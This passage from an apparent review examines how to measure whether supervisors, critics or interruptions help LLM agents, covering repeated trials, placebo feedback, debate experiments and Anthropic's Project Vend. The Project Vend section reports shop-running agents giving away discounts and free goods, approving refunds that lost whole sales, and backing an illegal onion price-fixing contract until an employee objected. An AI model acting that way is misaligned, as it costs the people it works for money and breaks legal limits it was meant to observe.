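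*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) suggests that knowing the outcome can matter more than the feedback's details. In its experiment, a check based on the true result accepted or rejected each change the agent made. Removing the numbers from the feedback and leaving only the verdict made little difference, although the test had only three repetitions.

### Chance

Repeated runs matter even when the model's settings are meant to remove randomness. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor direct a coding agent through a particle physics analysis. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but the results still varied. The first stage succeeded in 58% of 219 trials, with an uncertainty of 3 percentage points, compared with about 16 points if they had run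 only ten trials. The trials measure how reliable the pair is, but they can't show what the supervisor adds because they don't include the coding agent working alone.

Mei and colleagues repeated their runs and compared Opera with two simpler critics on the same review schedule. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the better of the simpler critics produced 52% to 70% of Opera's gain, depending on the benchmark. Opera led it by 1.6 to 3.8 points, while the standard deviation of the critics' scores ranged from 2.3 to 4.7 points. These results are stronger evidence that a critic helped than that Opera's particular design did.

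### Messages without useful advice

An interruption can change a run even if its message is useless. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a puzzle. The evidence that all five could see favored the wrong candidate, while the evidence divided among them favored the right one.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vote among 30 independent answers | 1.0% |
| Debate, at about the same token cost | 18.2% |
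| Debate with messages taken from other puzzles | 24.8% |
| Guessing among the four candidates | 25.0% |

With nearly equal compute, the debate beat the vote by 17 points, but it scored even higher when the agents read irrelevant messages instead of each other's. The gain is therefore not strong evidence that the agents shared useful information. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer 4.4% of the time after reading their real messages and 63.0% of the time after reading irrelevant ones. The irrelevant messages seem to have helped by disrupting agreement on a wrong answer. They also used 48% more tokens. The model was small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

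An irrelevant message is easy to recognize, so it makes a weak placebo. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a more convincing one for a model that writes software tests. Real feedback shows the model which test inputs exposed which faults. The placebo has the same format, length and number of rounds, but matches inputs to faults at random.

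*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), another version of Vasudev and colleagues' paper, compares interventions with and without the warning text. Qwen-3-8B did better when the system intervened without the warning, apparently because the text distracted it. GLM-4.7 did worse without the warning.

### A manager in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows that measuring only what a manager was supposed to fix can be misleading. In the first phase, a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly because it gave away discounts and free items. For the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets, required reports and had to approve financial decisions.

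Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the manager, Cash, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire sale. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite the manager.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Both supported a contract to fix the price of onions in advance until an employee pointed out that US law forbids it. On some nights they also exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

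Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to other changes than to the manager. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and could always see what it had paid for an item. A separate agent took over custom merchandise. The shop also got newer models during the same period, and no second shop ran without the manager. It's therefore impossible to tell from the profits how much any one change contributed.
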